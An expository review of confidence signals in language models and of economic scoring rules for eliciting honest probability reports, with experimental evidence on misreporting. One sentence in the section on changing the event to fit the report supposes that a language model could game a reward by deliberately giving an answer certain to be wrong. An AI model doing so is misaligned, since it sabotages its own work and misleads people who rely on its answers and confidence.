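Asking for another kind of response instead of a number has a larger effect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. If all three expressed the same underlying confidence, they should correlate strongly, but the correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and the decision to answer, and 0.25 between labels and that decision.

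Clustering explains part of the weak correlation, since 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher and so had little room to vary with anything else. But the model also passed on 27% of the questions where it had stated 90 or more. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, so answering raised the expected score at any confidence above two thirds. A model that really was 90% confident and was trying to maximize its score would have answered.

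### Hearsay and repeated estimates

The same problem arises when a model has to revise a probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. In separate requests, the prompt added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For instance, news of a nearby water festival makes it less likely that wet ground means rain. The added sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 configurations, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.5 and Google's gemini-3.8-flash.

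With the first wording, every configuration moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. Hearsay deserves less weight, so a smaller update is not in itself a fault, but the update should still go in the right direction. In gpt-6.1-sol and the two other models that Jhang examined first, the hearsay wording also made movement in the wrong direction more common. For gpt-6.1-sol, it rose from 9% to 12% of cases.

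Jhang's other manipulation changed only the response format. The model gave five probability estimates with a weight for each, instead of a single probability, and Jhang took the weighted average. This made extreme reports (5% or less, or 95% or more) rarer in all 15 configurations, but it usually made the updates smaller too.

| Model | Extreme reports, one estimate | Extreme reports, five estimates | Average update, one estimate | Average update, five estimates |
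|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Averaging pulls scattered estimates towards the middle, which explains part of the loss. When Jhang took only the estimate with the highest weight, Qwen3-8B recovered to about 14 points. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model from 2024, did not recover, so its individual estimates must have followed the evidence less closely. The scenes have no known true probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which format gives the right amount of updating. The newest of the three models changed least, but it ran inside a command-line tool with instructions that Jhang could not control.

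### Words in place of numbers

Asking for confidence in words avoids the clustering at round numbers, but researchers then have to decide what number each phrase stands for. Tian and colleagues converted the same ChatGPT phrases into numbers in two ways and got very different results. On science questions, the ECE was 0.166 when they used meanings from a survey of people and 0.064 when they used values fitted to the model's own accuracy. For GPT-4, it was 0.148 and 0.028.

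Models use the words roughly as people do, so the survey values roughly suit them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven words and phrases expresses. On average, the models ranked them in the same order as people do but mostly gave higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Asking for an explanation as well made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models.

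Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the reverse step, from numbers to words. They gave nine models a set of probabilities from an imagined forecasting system and asked them to choose the best of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input, but they did not reliably choose a stronger phrase for a higher probability. Their choices also depended on whether the forecast concerned cancer, floods or a restaurant. Stating the most likely value in the prompt reduced the effect of the topic but did not fix the ordering, so some of the distortion arises in choosing the phrase. Six of the nine models were small open ones with four to eight billion parameters, so the result is weaker evidence about the strongest systems.

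### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A fair comparison of sampling and stated confidence must follow Kim and Kang's rule that everything compared concerns the same answer. Tian and colleagues did not meet this rule, because sampling selected the most common of ten answers while the prompt for stated confidence produced a separate answer. The grading rule must also stay the same. If researchers tune a cut-off or fit a conversion for one signal, they should do so for the other.

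Researchers have to report the full prompt before the answer, the way of combining token probabilities, and the response scale or list of phrases, because none of these has a neutral setting. They should also report a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, since a model can have a low ECE without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, GPT-4 achieved an ECE of only 0.064 on mathematics by reporting 100% confidence in every answer.

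No context gives the "true" token probability, so Kim and Kang recommend measuring it in the context where it will be used. A system that decides whether to show its own answer should read the probability in the prompt that produced the answer. If the system chose a cut-off of 0.5 in that prompt but read the probabilities after the bare question, where they averaged 0.149, it would reject most of the same answers.

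## What makes a payment rule reward the truth?

Changing the wording or scale of a question can change what respondents report, but it gives them no reason to report what they believe. Economists try to give them one by paying them. They call a payment rule incentive compatible if a truthful report is the respondent's best choice, given stated assumptions about what the respondent wants. The Brier score is incentive compatible for anyone who wants the highest average payment. Most people in laboratory studies don't fit that description, so economists have spent decades looking for rules that work under weaker assumptions.

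### Risk aversion under the quadratic rule

When the Brier score determines a payment, economists call it the quadratic scoring rule. Suppose a respondent can earn up to $100 for reporting the probability *q* that it will rain tomorrow:

payment if it rains = $100 × [1 − (1 − *q*)²]

payment if it stays dry = $100 × (1 − *q*²)

She believes rain is 80% likely. If she reports 80%, she gets $96 if it rains and $36 if it doesn't, an average of $84. If she reports 73.7%, she gets $93.08 or $45.68, an average of $83.60. The lower report costs her 40 cents on average but improves her worst outcome by almost $10.

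A risk-averse person, who prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, may well accept that trade. Economists describe such a person with a utility function, a curve that converts money into its value to her and flattens as the sums grow. If utility is the square root of money, the first $25 is worth 5 units, and it takes another $75 to add 5 more. Leaving out a constant factor, a respondent with this utility and a belief of 0.8 maximizes

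U(*q*) = 0.8 √(1 − (1 − *q*)²) + 0.2 √(1 − *q*²)

The derivative is zero where

0.8 (1 − *q*) / √(1 − (1 − *q*)²) = 0.2 *q* / √(1 − *q*²)

and the solution is *q* ≈ 0.737. She values the resulting gamble as much as a certain $82.27, and the honest one as much as $81.69.

Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, give a formula for any utility function. If the respondent weighs the outcomes by her belief *p*, her best report satisfies

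*q* = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *u*′(dry) / *u*′(rain)]

where *u*′ is the utility of one extra dollar in each outcome. Our respondent has less money if it stays dry, so an extra dollar is worth 1.43 times as much to her then, and 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.43) is 0.737. For someone who cares only about the average, the ratio is 1 and the best report is the belief.

With square-root utility, a belief of 60% leads to a report of 57.5%, a belief of 95% to 89.5% and a belief of 20% to 26.3%. Each report is closer to 50% than the belief behind it. A researcher who compared these reports with outcomes would conclude that the respondent was underconfident, even if her beliefs were perfectly calibrated.

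### Three attempts to repair the quadratic rule

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that researchers should keep the stakes small. With square-root utility, the best report stays at 73.7%, because dividing every payment by 100 divides every utility by 10. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of elicitation methods, cites a proof that smaller payments help only people whose relative risk aversion rises with the stakes. These people grow more cautious about gambling a given share of a sum as the sum gets larger. There is some experimental evidence of this pattern. But smaller payments also give people less reason to think about their answers.

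A researcher who knew the respondent's utility function could correct for it. If utility is the square root of money, the rule would pay $100 times the square of the score, so a report of 80% would earn $92.16 or $12.96, depending on the outcome. The respondent's utility would then be proportional to the original score, making honesty optimal again.

Researchers rarely know the utility function, but they can estimate the distortion. They first ask for reports on events with known odds, such as throws of dice. If the respondent reports 73.7% for an event with a known probability of 80%, the researchers later read that person's reports of 73.7% as 80%. This method requires extra questions, and it fails when a person gives the same report for several probabilities. Schlag and colleagues note that many participants in one such study reported 50% for a range of intermediate odds.

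The researcher sees one number but has two unknowns, the respondent's belief and their attitude to risk. A report of 73.7% could come from our respondent or from someone who believes 73.7% and cares only about the average payment. Schotter and Trevino use this to explain why no rule that pays a fixed sum for each combination of report and outcome can get truthful reports from people with every attitude to risk.

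### Paying in chances of a prize

The payment can itself be a matter of chance, though. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, a paper published in 2013, keep the quadratic formula but use it to set the odds of winning one fixed prize. The respondent reports *q*, and everyone waits to see whether it rains. The experimenter then draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and awards the prize if the squared error of the report is smaller than that number. The squared error is (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it doesn't, so the chance of winning is

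1 − (1 − *q*)² if it rains

1 − *q*² if it stays dry

A report of 80% therefore wins with probability 96% in the rain and 36% in dry weather. These are the same numbers as before, but they are now percentages instead of dollars. For a belief *p*, the overall chance of winning is 1 minus the expected Brier loss:

chance(*q*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

The respondent ends up with either the prize or a smaller payment, which may be nothing. Her expected utility is

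*u*(smaller payment) + chance(*q*) × [*u*(prize) − *u*(smaller payment)]

The term in square brackets is positive for anyone who prefers the prize, and her report does not affect it. She can raise her expected utility only by raising her chance of winning, which is highest at *q* = *p*. The shape of the utility function no longer matters because only two of its values enter the calculation. Reporting 73.7% lowers her chance of winning from 84% to 83.6%.

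Hossain and Okui show that the result also holds for many people who don't maximize expected utility, as long as they always prefer a higher chance of the better prize. Under prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, Hossain and Okui also require that the smaller payment not feel like a gain. Otherwise the respondent might also value the chance of getting it. The experimenter can meet this condition by paying losers nothing or charging them a penalty.

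The respondent still has to combine her belief with the odds in the rule. If she thinks rain is 80% likely, and the rule gives her a 96% chance of winning if it rains and a 36% chance if it doesn't, she has to treat this as an overall 84% chance of winning. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) calls this step subjective-objective reduction and shows that someone who doesn't do it will misreport under at least some rescaled versions of the rule. Experiments outside belief elicitation mostly suggest that people don't do it reliably.

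The rule can also look as if it rewards shading. Take a respondent who believes that rain is only 5% likely:

| Report | Chance of winning if dry | Chance of winning if it rains | Overall chance, given a 5% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.75% | 9.75% | 95.25% |
| 25% | 93.75% | 43.75% | 91.25% |

Raising the report to 25% lowers the chance of winning the prize by 6 percentage points if it stays dry and raises it by 34 if it rains. The trade looks attractive to anyone who forgets how unlikely rain is. Healy derives that every incentive-compatible scoring rule has this asymmetry, because the odds set the ratio between the gain in one outcome and the loss in the other from a small change in the report. For a 5% belief, that ratio is 19 to 1. The problem may matter in practice, since Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, found error rates above 40% among participants who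 had clear information about the binarized rule's incentives.

### Choosing between a bet and a lottery

In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a mechanism for finding out what an object is worth to someone. The person names a price, a random draw sets the actual price, and the person buys only if the draw is below the price they named. Economists later adapted it to probabilities, including Grether in 1981 and Karni, who analysed it formally in 2009. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents the version for beliefs as a list of 100 choices between two options. In every choice, option A is a bet that pays $20 if the event occurs. Option B is a lottery that pays $20 with a known probability, which rises by one percentage point from each choice to the next.

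The respondent does not have to fill in every row. She names the row where she would switch from the bet to the lottery, and the experimenter completes the list for her. The experimenter then draws one row at random and gives her the option she chose there. Some rows for our respondent, who believes that rain is 80% likely, are:

| Row | Option A | Option B | Choice if she reports 80% | Choice if she reports 90% |
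|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 if it rains | 1% chance of $20 | A | A |
| 50 | $20 if it rains | 50% chance of $20 | A | A |
| 79 | $20 if it rains | 79% chance of $20 | A | A |
| 80 | $20 if it rains | 80% chance of $20 | B (equally good) | A (equally good) |
| 85 | $20 if it rains | 85% chance of $20 | B | A |
| 90 | $20 if it rains | 90% chance of $20 | B | B |
| 100 | $20 if it rains | 100% chance of $20 | B | B |

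If she reports 90% and the experimenter draws row 85, she keeps a bet that she thinks has an 80% chance of paying instead of getting a lottery with an 85% chance. If she reports 70% and the experimenter draws row 75, she gets a lottery with a 75% chance instead of the 80% bet. Misreporting in either direction makes her worse off on some rows and better off on none. Both options pay the same $20, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter here either.

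With a continuous list, a report of *q* leaves her with the bet if the draw falls below *q*, and otherwise with a lottery whose odds average (1 + *q*)/2. Her overall chance of winning is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 + *q*)/2 = (1 + *p*²)/2 − (*q* − *p*)²/2

The last term is half the penalty for misreporting under the binarized rule. With a $20 prize, a report that is ten points off costs her about 10 cents on average, compared with 20 cents under the binarized rule, so neither rule gives her much incentive to be exact.

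With the list, the respondent never has to calculate this total. She can compare honesty with a lie row by row, and honesty is at least as good on every row. The list does require that she prefer one random payment to another if it gives her something at least as good whichever row comes up, an assumption Healy calls monotonicity. Healy argues that the list is therefore better than the binarized rule, because everyone who combines belief and odds as the binarized rule requires also satisfies monotonicity, but someone can satisfy monotonicity without combining them that way.

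People who satisfy monotonicity and also judge every multi-stage lottery only by its overall odds must be maximizing expected utility. Healy therefore warns that researchers who think people combine odds in this way, but doubt that they maximize expected utility, should not trust the list.

A person's honest choices may also fail to match her belief. Suppose someone thinks a football team has a 40% chance of winning. Given a choice between a bet on the team and a machine that pays with a known probability of 40%, people generally prefer the machine. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) use this case in *Belief elicitation in experiments* to illustrate ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. On the list, someone with this aversion might switch to the lottery at 35%. Her switch point would reflect both her belief and her dislike of ambiguity, even though she chose honestly on every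 row.

Karni also described the mechanism as an auction in which the known odds rise from zero and the respondent drops out once the odds reach her belief. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares this "clock" version with one in which respondents state a number, and finds the clock more accurate when enough respondents are naive about the incentives.

### Hedging against other income

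All of these rules assume that the respondent's other income does not depend on the event. Suppose that our respondent sells umbrellas and will earn $100 if it rains. She still has square-root utility and believes that rain is 80% likely, and the binarized rule offers her a prize of $100. If it rains, the prize takes her from $100 to $200, which adds 4.14 units of utility. If it stays dry, it takes her from nothing to $100, which adds 10. Call these gains *a* and *b*. Her best report is

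*q* = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

which is 62%. By reporting less than she believes, she improves her chance of the prize in dry weather, when she needs it more. The choice list leads to the same 62%, because the bet pays her only when she is already doing well. Under the quadratic rule in money, with a maximum of $100, her best report falls from 73.7% to 68%.

Paying in chances of a prize therefore removes the effect of risk aversion only when the prize is worth the same in both outcomes. A researcher who doesn't know *a* and *b* can't work back from 62% to 80%. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit and cite a proof that no scoring rule overcomes it without full knowledge of the utility function. According to Schlag and colleagues, the ways around the proof require either further elicitation tasks or payments so large that the utility curve becomes nearly flat. The forecaster's stake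 in the outcome need not be money. Blanco and colleagues mention a surgeon who predicts the outcome of an operation and is concerned about their reputation.

Experimenters can create such a stake themselves by paying people for both a decision and a prediction about the same event. Blanco and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B and earn money only if their choices match. Each player also earns the same amount for correctly guessing the other's choice. Suppose that amount is $10 and a player believes there is a 65% chance that the other will choose A. If she chooses A and guesses A, she has a 65% chance of $20 and otherwise gets nothing. If she chooses A and guesses B, either her choice or her guess will pay, but not both, so she gets $10 for certain. If her utility is the square root of the money she receives, the certain $10 is worth 3.16 and the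 gamble 2.91, so she guesses B although she expects A. She would do the same if she put the chance of A anywhere between 50% and about 71%.

### Paying for one task at random

The standard remedy is to pay for either the decision or the guess, chosen at random after the player has completed both. A good result in one task then can't make up for a bad result in the other. If the draw selects the decision, her guess doesn't affect her payment. If it selects the guess, A wins with probability 65% and B with probability 35%. Overall, guessing A gives her a 65% chance of being paid and guessing B gives her 50%. The experimenter can double the payments to keep the average value of each task the same.

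The remedy, paying for one of the tasks, works only if the respondent treats each task as if it were the only one. The choice list depends on the same assumption, since the experimenter also pays for just one of its many choices.

Blanco and colleagues tested the remedy in a similar game, using a deliberately crude payment for guesses that made hedging easy to spot. When they paid for both tasks, 13 of 40 participants (32.5%) made the choices that hedging would produce. When they paid for one at random, 12 of 74 (16%) did. With so few participants, the difference is only borderline significant. The participants' explanations differed more clearly, with 15 of the 40 describing the opportunity to hedge, against 2 of the 74. Some who saw the opportunity did not take it but expected others to, and changed their own decision in response, so hedging by a few people can distort the choices of the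 rest. In a more complicated game, where the opportunity was harder to see and worth less, the researchers found no sign of hedging.

Random payment did not eliminate all such choices. A few participants explained that they wanted to be right in exactly one task, because this guaranteed them a 50% chance of being paid whatever the other player did. This can make sense for someone who is averse to ambiguity and thinks her 65% estimate is poorly supported, but not for someone who trusts it.

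Experimenters can also ask about a player the respondent is not matched with, although the respondent can still hedge if they expect all players to behave alike. Or they can leave the guesses unpaid, but this removes the reward for accuracy along with the opportunity to hedge. None of these measures helps with the umbrella seller or the surgeon, because the experimenter doesn't control their stakes.

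### Changing the event to fit the report

Schlag and colleagues assume in their survey that the outcome is independent of the report. This is reasonable for rain, but not for a student who predicts whether she will pass a test. Suppose she has an 80% chance of passing, cares only about the prize and faces the binarized rule. Her chance of winning is 84% if she does her best and reports 80%, but 100% if she fails on purpose and reports 0%.

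Her report of 0% would be honest, because she knows that she will fail. The rule would reward a true report but distort what it was meant to measure. This happens because an honest respondent's chance of winning, 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), is lowest at 50% and rises towards either extreme, so the rule rewards certainty of any kind. A language model that writes both an answer and its confidence is in the student's position, since it can choose an answer that is certain to be wrong.

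The choice list creates a different incentive, because an honest respondent's chance of winning is (1 + *p*²)/2, which always rises with *p*. The student would win with probability 82% if she tried her best and only 50% if she failed on purpose, so she has a reason to pass. But the same incentive would be harmful if the event were bad. A manager who predicts whether a project will run late would gain by delaying it.

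Paying for one task at random does not remove either incentive, but it can weaken them if the student also earns money for passing, because she then has to weigh the lost earnings against the better odds of the prize. Whether she still gains from sabotage depends on the size of the two payments.

The first four mechanisms in the table also need an outcome that someone can check before paying. Some rules avoid this requirement by comparing respondents' answers with one another.

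| Mechanism | What it assumes about the respondent | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule paid in money | Wants the highest average payment; has no stake in the event and no influence over it | Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50% |
| Quadratic rule with a correction from known odds | Distorts known and unknown odds alike, and gives a different report for each belief; no stake or influence | Needs many extra questions; fails when people report 50% for a range of beliefs |
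| Binarized scoring rule | Prefers the prize and combines belief and stated odds into one chance; no stake or influence | Shading can look attractive; small misreports cost little; can reward sabotage |
| Becker-DeGroot-Marschak list | Takes the better option on every row and treats a belief like known odds; no stake or influence | Dislike of unknown odds lowers the switch point; misreports cost half as much as under the binarized rule; rewards making the event happen |
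| Payment for one random task, added to any of these | Treats each task as if it were the only one | Does not remove outside stakes or influence; people who dislike unknown odds may still hedge |

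## Do people tell the truth under these rules?

The proofs behind these payment rules rely on certain assumptions about the respondent. It is hard to test whether real people report truthfully, because researchers can't normally observe beliefs. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling participants the odds of an event and asking them to report those odds. If someone has just read that the chance is 80% and reports 70%, a mistaken belief is unlikely to be the reason.

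The experiment used the binarized scoring rule, which many economists preferred because risk aversion should not affect people's reports under it. Danz and colleagues argue that a rule should also be behaviorally incentive compatible, meaning that people who know the incentives report truthfully. They propose two tests that are less strict than requiring perfect honesty. First, information about the incentives should make reports more truthful. Second, when people choose directly among the payments, with no mention of beliefs, most should pick the one that is best for them in theory.

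### What happened when participants saw the numbers

Each group consisted of about 60 undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters told participants that the chance of red was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, then selected a red or a blue urn at random. Participants reported the chance of red on a slider and could win $8. Everyone read that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment.

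The full-information group read how the rule worked and saw their chance of winning with each urn as they moved the slider. In this group, 41.5% of reports differed from the stated odds, compared with 21.7% in a group that saw no numbers about the payment. Almost all of the difference came from odds other than 50%, where the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. At even odds, the rates were 24.6% and 23.7%.

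Few of these false reports were accidental. They missed the stated odds by 17 percentage points on average, and ignoring errors of up to five points only lowers the share of false reports from 52.8% to 40.6%. With full information, 28.3% of the reports on uneven odds moved towards 50% and 17.2% moved towards the nearer end of the scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference between groups is clearer, since only 5.8% of reports moved towards 50% when participants saw no numbers.

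Participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported, so risk aversion, the usual explanation for such a pull under the quadratic rule, is unlikely to be the cause here.

### Why shading is cheap

For a participant who knows that the chance of red is 80%, the binarized rule offers these chances of winning:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
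|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Someone who believes 80% but reports 70% lowers their chance of winning an $8 prize by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. The experimenters paid for one of three guesses in two of the ten rounds, so any single guess had a 1 in 15 chance of counting, and the average cost of misreporting it this way was about half a cent. Small misreports lose so little because the expected loss grows with the square of the misreport.

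The small loss in the chance of winning doesn't explain why people shifted their reports toward the middle, since reporting 90% reduces that chance just as little. The bottom row suggests what attracted them. Some participants said they reported 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. One called this their best chance of making money, which is a mistake when the probability is 80%. Another described it as the choice of a risk-averse person, but a cautious person who wants the prize should still prefer an 84% chance to a 75% chance.

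Changing the formula can't make the incentive steeper for every belief. Under a smooth rule that rewards reports with a chance of winning one prize, a small misreport *d* lowers that chance by about *k* × *d*², where *k* can vary with the belief. The binarized quadratic rule has *k* = 1 for every belief. Healy shows that *k* cannot average more than 1 over all beliefs, because a chance of winning must stay between 0 and 100%. A rule with a larger penalty for misreporting a belief of 80% must therefore have a smaller penalty at some other belief. The experimenter can offer a larger prize, but this soon becomes expensive.

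### The calculator, the feedback and the bare choice

Danz and colleagues then varied the information to find out what caused the false reports.

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all odds | False reports, odds other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy maximizes the chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a description of the rule without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
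| Chances earned, shown after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Chances earned, shown after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full information plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Participants could enter a belief into the calculator and see the overall chance of winning for every possible report, so they no longer had to combine the two chances themselves. False reports became somewhat less common, though the reduction was not statistically clear, and the pull towards 50% disappeared. For uneven odds, Danz and colleagues attribute about 38% of the original false reports to the task itself, since these occurred without any numbers. They attribute another 25% to failure to combine the chances and the remaining 37% to other effects of the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. This division is rough because the calculator mainly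 helped participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, so some of the others may still have failed to combine the chances.

The feedback group began with the same instructions as the no-information group and learned its chances of winning only after each round. Its false reports increased during the session, which supports the claim that the incentives caused them. But by the last two rounds, 27.5% of its reports on uneven odds had moved towards the nearer end of the scale and only 8.7% towards 50%, so gradual learning did not reproduce the pull to the center.

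The incentives-only version tested the second condition. In it, 162 participants chose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets with the same odds as the binarized rule, knowing that the red ticket would count with probability 20% or 30%. They weren't told which pair was best. When the probability was 20%, 50.6% of participants chose a pair closer to the center than the best one and 19.8% chose a pair closer to the nearer extreme, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When it was 30%, at most 43% did. Participants weren't asked for a belief, so confusion about reporting a probability can't explain their choices. The choices don't show a strong preference for the center either, because the pairs next to the best one were nearly as good.

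### A bias that changed a study's conclusion

To see whether the problem affects ordinary research, where people are rarely paid to repeat odds they have just read, Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 study of gender and competition. Participants added two-digit numbers, first for 50 cents per correct answer, then in a four-person tournament where only the winner was paid, at $2 per correct answer. They then chose one of the two schemes for another round, and later reported their chances of having come first, second, third and fourth in the tournament.

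The original study found that men entered the tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident. The new version used the binarized rule for the confidence question and showed the rule's numbers to only one group.

| Comparison of men and women with equal performance | Numbers withheld | Numbers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Men's extra stated chance of coming first | 15 points | 4 points |
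| Men's extra probability of entering the tournament | 26 points | 36 points |
| The same, after allowing for stated confidence | 15 points | 38 points |

When the numbers are withheld, confidence appears to explain a good part of the gap in entry between men and women, as in the original study. The confidence gap is no longer statistically significant when the numbers are shown, so a researcher would conclude that confidence explains none of the gap in entry. The pull towards the middle affected men more because their reports started further from it.

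The replication had only 142 participants in its main analysis. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the difference could be due to chance. The main evidence that the incentives caused it comes from the urn experiment, whose results predicted this pattern. Danz and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that used the binarized rule, and about 70% of them gave participants numerical information about the incentives. If the bias is general, many published estimates of differences in belief are too small.

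### Other laboratories, other screens

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias by re-analysing the Pittsburgh data. This makes an error in the original calculations less likely but doesn't show that other participants would behave the same way. In their review *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude more broadly that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The review's accompanying files, *Data and Code for: Evaluating behavioral incentive compatibility*, use data from three earlier experiments by other teams as well as the 2022 one.

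*Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, by Healy and Kagel, provides the main evidence on the other side. They asked 307 participants at Ohio State University eleven questions. Participants worked in pairs either first or later, and each pair had to agree on an answer in a chat window. The chats showed the researchers what people believed and whether they planned to report something else. Participants faced the binarized rule, the price list (the list of choices between a bet and a lottery) or no details about the payment.

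For a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20, 97% of participants working alone gave the right probability under the binarized rule, 92% under the price list and 92% without details. For a coin toss, the figures were 85%, 92% and 94%. In the chats, pairs gave an answer that differed from a belief they had stated 8 times out of 671 under the binarized rule and 3 times out of 671 under the price list. They used the binarized rule's on-screen calculator mostly on questions they found hard. On a question involving the capital of Australia, one participant had said 90% and both partners wanted to go higher. They agreed on 100% after noticing that it seemed to give a better chance of winning.

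This is good evidence that people rarely plan to manipulate their reports, but weaker evidence that their reports don't shift towards 50%. The Pittsburgh reports moved on average 29% of the way towards 50% when the odds were 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when they were 30% or 70%. Healy and Kagel's two easy probability questions had answers of 60% and 50%, where any such shift would be small or absent. Working in pairs also tended to reduce misreporting, so the chats may understate how much people misreport alone.

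Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen contributed to the bias. Its slider was hard to set exactly, the true odds appeared in small print, and the chances of winning changed with every movement. The slider alone can't be the cause, because the no-information group used it too, but the changing numbers could be. In Healy's follow-up on the participant recruitment site Prolific, 86% passed a comprehension test when the screen displayed the binarized rule's details, and 95% passed when only the instructions explained them. Healy and Kagel conclude that the interface affects results. They call their test a "robust" replication rather than an exact one because it also changed the participants, the illustrations and the scaling of the payments.

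Explaining the mechanism behind the price list can also increase false reports, as Sun (2022) found in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*. The study tested the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism on 99 Prolific participants, who typed in a probability instead of completing a list. Participants who missed at least one of four comprehension questions gave false reports 23 percentage points more often than the uninformed group, while those who answered all four correctly differed from it by only one point. Some of the 23 points may reflect carelessness, because careless people fail comprehension tests and would probably make more errors under any instructions. Still, participants took an average of two and a half minutes to read the full explanation, and it did not lead them to spend longer on the questions.

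### Paying for accuracy or just asking

A researcher could also pay everyone a fixed fee and ask for an honest answer, but earlier laboratory work gives some reasons not to. According to Healy's survey, Palfrey and Wang found that beliefs collected under proper scoring rules made better forecasts than those collected under the linear rule, and Armantier and Treich found that reports varied more without incentives. Offerman and Sonnemans, however, found no advantage for the quadratic rule over a flat fee.

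People also act on the beliefs they report for payment. Schotter and Trevino conclude that such beliefs are meaningful despite some problems with the methods. In one set of games with three options each, players chose the option that was best given their stated belief about the opponent 69% of the time. Comparing what people report with what they do provides useful evidence on honesty.

*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared the binarized rule, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and a flat fee among 470 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For events with known odds, such as dice rolls, average accuracy was the same under all three, although less educated participants did better under the two complex rules. The flat fee took the least time, and participants found the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism hardest to understand.

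Results differed between the payment rules when participants judged whether factual statements were true and how many other people knew the answers. Participants reported exactly 50% most often under the flat fee and least often under the binarized rule. Burdea and Woon suggest that incentives help mainly by getting people to form a belief instead of answering 50% to save effort.

In Pittsburgh the binarized rule seemed to have the opposite effect. Participants had to update their beliefs after drawing balls from the urn. When the correct answer was far from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of those with full information reported exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of those who weren't shown the numbers. But the second group knew they could still win a prize for accuracy, while Burdea and Woon's flat-fee group earned 20 cents per answer whatever they said. The Pittsburgh experiment therefore shows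 that giving people the numbers can distort their answers, but it doesn't show that researchers should stop paying for accuracy.

A later paper by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and the binarized rule both demanded considerably more mental effort than a plain question. The research centre's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, reports that neither improved average accuracy, and that the binarized rule produced larger and more systematic errors than simply asking. Good number skills reduced errors under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism but not under the binarized rule. All of these questions concerned known odds, where extra thought helps little, so the results are weaker evidence about beliefs that take effort to form.

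Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed the wider literature and found that complex incentivized methods do not systematically outperform plain questions. They don't recommend abandoning payment, since unpaid respondents may give a default answer or one that makes them look good. They suspect that simple payments would work better than either complex methods or unpaid questions, but found very few studies that tested this.

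### Simpler questions and less detail

One simple method is to ask people which event is more likely and pay a prize if the event they name happens. Someone who believes that red is 80% likely has an 80% chance of the prize if she names red and 20% if she names blue, so a false answer lowers her chance by 60 percentage points instead of one. However, the researcher learns only that her belief is above one half, and a false answer lowers her chance by less as her belief approaches one half. Danz and colleagues think the stronger incentive is worth the loss of detail in many studies. For example, if a theory predicts that people change their behaviour once a belief passes 30%, the researcher can ask whether the belief is above or below 30%.

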